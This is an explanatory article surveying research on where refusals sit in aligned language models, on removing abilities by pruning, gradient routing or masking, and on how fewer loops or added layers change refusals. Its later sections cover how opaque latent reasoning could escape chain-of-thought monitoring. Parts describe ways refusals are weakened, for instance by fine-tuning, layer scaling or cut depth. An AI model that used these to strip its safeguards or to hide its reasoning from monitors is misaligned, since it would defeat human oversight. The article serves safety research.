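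Chat models refuse some requests because their developers trained them to, as part of a process called alignment. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the layers responsible in four aligned models. They put every request into the same template, so the prompt always ended with the same token, and that token always started with the same hidden state. Any difference further up the stack had to come from what the layers had read in the request. For each layer they calculated

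gap = average of [ angle(harmless, harmful) − angle(harmless, another harmless) ]

where each angle is between the last token's hidden states for two requests.

The gap was close to zero in the first few layers, grew in the middle layers and then levelled off. Three of the models have public pre-alignment versions, which showed no noticeable gap at any depth. Li, Yao and colleagues conclude that alignment creates a contiguous block of "safety layers" that detect harmful requests. The measurement doesn't quite establish this, because the researchers did not centre the hidden states before comparing them, so the pre-alignment versions may represent harmfulness in a way that the angles don't show.

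To find the borders of the block, they multiplied the weights of different ranges of layers by a constant close to 1 and counted how many of 721 harmless requests the model refused. The requests contained dangerous-sounding verbs, such as "kill" in a question about killing a computer process. Llama 2 7B Chat normally refused 169 of them, but it refused 297 when the weights of layers 6 to 14 were increased by 15%. When the range also included layer 5, the number fell to 189. Adding one layer therefore removed 108 of the 128 additional refusals, a sharper border than most experiments on whole layers have found. The upper border is less sharp. For ranges starting at layer 9, the model refused 227 requests when the range ended at layer 13, 237 when it ended at layer 14, and 218 when it ended at layer 15.

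The practical use is in fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. Li, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned each model on ordinary conversations, then measured the percentage of 520 harmful requests it answered.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | All layers trained | Safety layers frozen | Selected neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.77 | 44.42 | 9.62 | 43.65 |
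| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.35 | 10.58 | 2.88 | 12.69 |
| Gemma 2B | 3.27 | 18.27 | 5.58 | 17.69 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.77 | 40.00 | 7.12 | 38.46 |

The last column shows models with the same proportion of individual neurons frozen, chosen by an earlier method for finding neurons that matter for safety. Freezing these neurons gave almost no protection, and the same was true of freezing other contiguous ranges of layers. The models with frozen safety layers learned the new task about as well as the others.

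Freezing the safety layers gave only partial protection when the training data included harmful examples. When these made up a sixth of the data, Llama 2 answered 68.3% of harmful requests with the layers frozen and 93.5% without freezing. The remaining layers can presumably learn to ignore what the frozen ones detect.

Li, Yao and colleagues also moved the second half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's layers into the version from before alignment. The hybrid answered questions better but still didn't refuse harmful ones, which suggests refusals depend on earlier layers. If the safety layers are a module, moving only those layers should make the unaligned model refuse harmful questions.

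*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) argues against a separable part of this kind. It reports on a search for sets of directions, in the weights and in the hidden states, that affect only safety. The directions that strongly affected behaviour increased both usefulness and harmfulness, and harmful and useful prompts activated overlapping regions. A range of layers may still matter more than others for refusals while using directions that also serve other purposes, which would make it a functional region rather than a module. Where refusals do depend heavily on a small part of a model, small edits to that part can also weaken them.

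### Deleting an ability from a finished model

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove the ability to write computer code from trained models. Their method, selective pruning, gives each neuron n the score

score(n) = I_forget(n) / (I_retain(n) + ε)

I is the neuron's importance for a set of texts, usually its average absolute activation. The "forget" texts represent the unwanted skill, the "retain" texts represent everything else, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6. One that averages 0.9 on both scores about 1, so it is deleted later, even though it is more active on code than the first neuron. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the highest-scoring 2% of feed-forward neurons, recalculated the scores and repeated the process, because other neurons sometimes take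 over a deleted neuron's function.

The method impaired the targeted skill most, but it also impaired others. In OPT-6.7B, a Meta model, accuracy in predicting the next token of code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, and by about 80% when general accuracy had fallen by 20%. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder than removing code while keeping general text, as we would expect if related skills share neurons.

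Removing narrower behaviours does less harm to a model's general performance. Deleting 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large reduced the share of toxic comments it generated from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama 2 7B, the share fell from 1.5% to zero and the MMLU score fell by 0.6 points. These tests measured toxic output under particular prompts, so they don't show whether the models can still produce it under others.

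Separability also varied between models. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted feed-forward neurons from each model and measured how much more accuracy it lost on code than on general text. The largest difference was 59.6 points in OPT-1.3B and 46.2 in Pythia-1.4B. They suspect that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, makes neurons more specialised, since OPT was trained with it and Pythia wasn't. The models also differ in their training data and activation functions, so this comparison can't establish whether dropout is the cause.

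In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested how quickly pruned models relearn, which Pochinkov and Schoots did not. They used smaller models that label names in text. They deleted the half of DistilBERT's neurons most associated with place names. Its F1 score, which combines the share of names it finds with the share of its labels that are right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, it recovered to 0.915. The concept had moved to earlier layers, often into neurons that had previously responded to similar words.

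The model had needed only three passes to learn the task originally, so the speed of its recovery doesn't show whether knowledge of place names survived the deletion. To find out, one would have to compare the pruned model with one that had never learned place names.

### Finding a function and choosing where to edit

Selective pruning relies on the assumption that an ability should be removed where its activity shows up. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) challenges this kind of inference. Researchers often confirm that they have located a fact by editing the model there and checking that its behaviour changes. But a successful edit doesn't by itself show that edits work better where the evidence of location is stronger, that the edit has to be made there, or that no other place would be better.

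If layer 10 adds a fact to the residual stream, an edit to layer 15 can cancel or override it before the model answers. The edit's success therefore isn't evidence that layer 15 stores the fact, and knowing that layer 10 supplies the fact doesn't make layer 10 the best place to intervene.

The neurons that respond most to a concept may not be the ones a task needs most. In Lo and colleagues' control experiment on DistilGPT2, deleting neurons at random reduced the F1 score from 0.443 to 0.219, a larger drop than deleting the same number of neurons associated with place names caused. Li, Yao and colleagues' freezing experiments address this problem better because they compared the safety layers with other places to intervene. Their comparison identifies a good place to protect refusals during fine-tuning, but the best place to remove or repair them could be elsewhere.

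### Making an ability removable during training

Another approach is to decide where an ability will go before the model learns it. In ordinary training, backpropagation calculates how each weight should change to improve the model's predictions, and any text can change any weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block some of these changes so that texts on a chosen subject mainly change a chosen part of the network. After training, they delete that part.

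Cloud and colleagues first tried to remove knowledge from a language model using a 28-million-parameter model and a collection of children's stories. The knowledge to be removed was that of stories mentioning forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the collection. They added neurons to the model and directed learning from selected tokens in those stories to the added neurons. After training, they deleted these neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair it.

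An obvious alternative to gradient routing is to leave the forest stories out of the training data. This gave the best resistance to relearning when every forest story was labelled. When some labels were missing, gradient routing worked better, because a filtered model still learns about forests from the unlabelled stories. In the routed model, the dedicated neurons already help to predict those stories, so the other neurons have less left to learn, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Absorption also extends to related words. In another model, they directed learning about the token "California" to a single entry of the hidden state, and tokens for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento became associated with that entry too.

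The drawback is damage to the model's other abilities. The model with forest stories got worse at the other stories, and the damage grew as more data went through the dedicated neurons. In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues directed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general text, so the deletion was not selective at first. After the model had 32 steps of repair on general text and was briefly retrained on two virology examples, the loss was 0.182 higher than before the deletion on virology and 0.032 higher on general text. These are increases in perplexity of about 20% and 3%, so the removal ended up selective but left much of the ability to predict virology texts intact.

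Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. In every layer of a 254-million-parameter model, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. They then trained the model on Wikipedia with a different rule for each kind of article:

- Articles labelled as biology change only the reserved weights.
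- A tenth of the other articles run with the reserved weights switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- The remaining articles train the whole model in the usual way.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. For the biology articles, a weight w changes according to

w ← w − η m (∂L/∂w)

where L is the loss, η is the size of the training step, and m is 1 for reserved weights and 0 for the rest. (This is the simplest form of training; practical versions adjust the step for each weight.) Cloud and colleagues had instead blocked the learning signal on its way back through the network, which disturbs the learning of earlier layers and still lets some biology reach unreserved weights.

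At any given level of general ability, the resulting model was worse at predicting biology articles than models trained on filtered data. Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology articles as well as a normally trained model.

| Method | Steps to relearn | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
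| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

RMU is an unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its hidden states on an unwanted subject. The model relearned the subject quickly afterwards, so most of the knowledge must have survived. The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology text (3.7% of 3.7 billion), and relearning after selective gradient masking took about two thirds as much. Part of this resistance may come from the masked model being slightly worse overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with models that had trained on filtered data for less time and were equally good at general text, its advantage over the model with the weaker filter disappeared late in relearning.

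A separate experiment measured the effect of missing labels in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the ability to remove. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label, the model kept as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. This leakage, 0.7% of the unlabeled tokens, shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

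Training with this method takes more computation to reach the same general ability. Shilov and colleagues give the increase as 5% in one part of their paper and 6% in another. Their models are far smaller than commercial ones, and a higher loss on biology articles doesn't prove that a model can't help with a dangerous task. Someone could also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

### What this implies about ordinary models

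Gradient routing uses standard attention heads and feed-forward neurons, so the transformer architecture evidently allows an ability to occupy a small, removable part. If ordinary training also produced such parts, a developer could find and delete them afterwards, without choosing their location in advance or slowing down training. But finished models lose other skills when pruned and relearn quickly after RMU, which suggests that ordinary training spreads abilities across shared neurons.

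Ordinary training might still produce removable parts that no one has found. Cloud and colleagues suggest that pruned models relearn quickly because it is very hard to identify the exact set of weights behind a task after training. RMU is also a poor test, because it corrupts hidden states rather than trying to delete a part. A fairer test would be to selectively prune neurons from Shilov and colleagues' normally trained Wikipedia model until its biology loss matched the masked model's, then count the steps each model needs to relearn biology. If the pruned model also needed about 350 steps, and pruning did little damage to other subjects, ordinary training would have produced a removable part.

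### Refusals after layers are removed or repeated

No one seems to have published measurements of refusals or truthfulness in a frozen model with repeated layers. Ng mentions disordered behaviour in some of his rearranged models, but only informally. RYS-XLarge and Devstral scored lower on following instructions, but those scores don't show what happens to refusals.

There is slightly more evidence on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Repeating layers can shift confidence in either direction. Sukthanker and Cameron found loops that made overconfident models less certain, while Lad and colleagues found that repeating late layers narrowed a model's predictions. These results concern next-token probabilities, so a model could still state a false answer confidently in words.

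The closest safety test uses models trained to run the same layers repeatedly in a loop. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) ran Ouro and Huginn with fewer loops than in training, as a company might do to save money. For comparison, they removed layers from Qwen3-1.7B, a model without a loop. They tested 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests, had another language model judge the answers, and excluded garbled text. The table shows percentages at full depth and at half depth.

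| Model | Depth | Mathematics solved | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B Thinking | Full | 77.5 | 87.3 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Ouro 1.4B Thinking | Half | 69.2 | 70.5 | 6.2 | 20.5 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking | Full | 80.0 | 88.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking | Half | 78.3 | 86.2 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Full | 73.3 | 80.3 | 5.3 | 8.9 |
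| Qwen3-1.7B | Half | 0.8 | 93.8 | 98.4 | 6.2 |

At half depth, the smaller Ouro model kept most of its mathematical ability but helped with harmful requests five times as often as at full depth, an increase that someone who checked only the mathematics scores could miss. The larger model changed little at half depth, but with a single pass it helped with 34.4% of harmful requests.

Qwen3-1.7B shows why refusals of harmful requests are not enough to measure safety. With half its layers it refused more of them than before, but it also refused nearly every harmless request and could hardly solve any mathematics problems. Azizi and colleagues therefore use the refusal gap:

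refusal gap = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

For Qwen3-1.7B, the gap fell from 75.0 points to −4.6. For the smaller Ouro model, it fell from 82.7 to 64.4.

The Ouro models could still recognise harm. After one pass, a simple classifier using the 1.4B Thinking model's hidden state ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 96.7% of the time, compared with 98.6% at full depth. So recognising a harmful request and refusing it are partly separate steps, at least in these models. The layers where harmful and harmless requests diverge in Li, Yao and colleagues' map may therefore not be the only ones that produce the refusal.

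Azizi and colleagues found that after safety training at randomly chosen depths, Huginn helped with at most 4.0% of harmful requests at every depth from 1 to 32 passes, compared with up to 19.4% after standard safety training. So refusals may hold only on paths through the layers like those used in safety training. Repeating a block in a frozen model creates a path that safety training never covered, but it keeps every original layer, so it might be less harmful than cutting the computation short.

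Azizi and colleagues' test would be easy to run on a frozen model with repeated layers. Layers 6 to 14 of Llama 2 7B Chat are a natural choice because strengthening them made the model refuse more harmless requests. Running them twice might do the same. Repeating an equal number of layers elsewhere would show whether any change in refusals comes from those layers in particular.

### Reasoning that never appears in the text

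Repeating layers raises another safety concern. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of harmful intentions. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, explain why the text is informative. In a standard transformer, information moves from earlier layers to later ones, and the result of a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back. A long chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through text. Repeating a block sends the output of a later layer into an earlier one without any token in between.

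Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much a model can compute between readable tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations that must run one after another without passing through anything a person can read. For a standard transformer it grows in proportion to

L (log T + log D)

where L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens, and D is the length of the hidden state. They calculated upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, ranging from 4,490 operations for the 1B model to 8,754 for the 12B and 11,662 for the 27B.

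The depth limit is proportional to L, so repeating layers raises it only in proportion to the number of layers added. Ng's repeat of seven layers out of 80 raises it by about 9%, and running the whole stack twice would roughly double it. By comparison, moving from Gemma 3 12B to 27B raises it by 33%. If monitoring still works after an ordinary increase in model size, one short repeat is unlikely to defeat it.

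The concern is much greater for models that feed their final hidden state back in as the next input instead of writing a token. An 80-layer model that did this 1,000 times could run 80,000 layers in sequence before producing any text, and this computation would be opaque if nobody could interpret the hidden states in between. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses a related measure that would probably grow slowly as standard transformers get larger but could increase greatly in models that reason in their hidden states.

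Loops learned in training fall between these cases. With 32 passes, Huginn runs 16.5 times as many layers as it would with one, and Zhu and colleagues' small looped models did nested arithmetic without writing any steps. An upper limit on depth limits how much unwritten computation is possible, but doesn't show how much of it a model uses for reasoning. The reassurance about repeats also depends on the number of passes staying small and fixed. If a model could run a block any number of times before writing the next token, its opaque depth would have no fixed limit.
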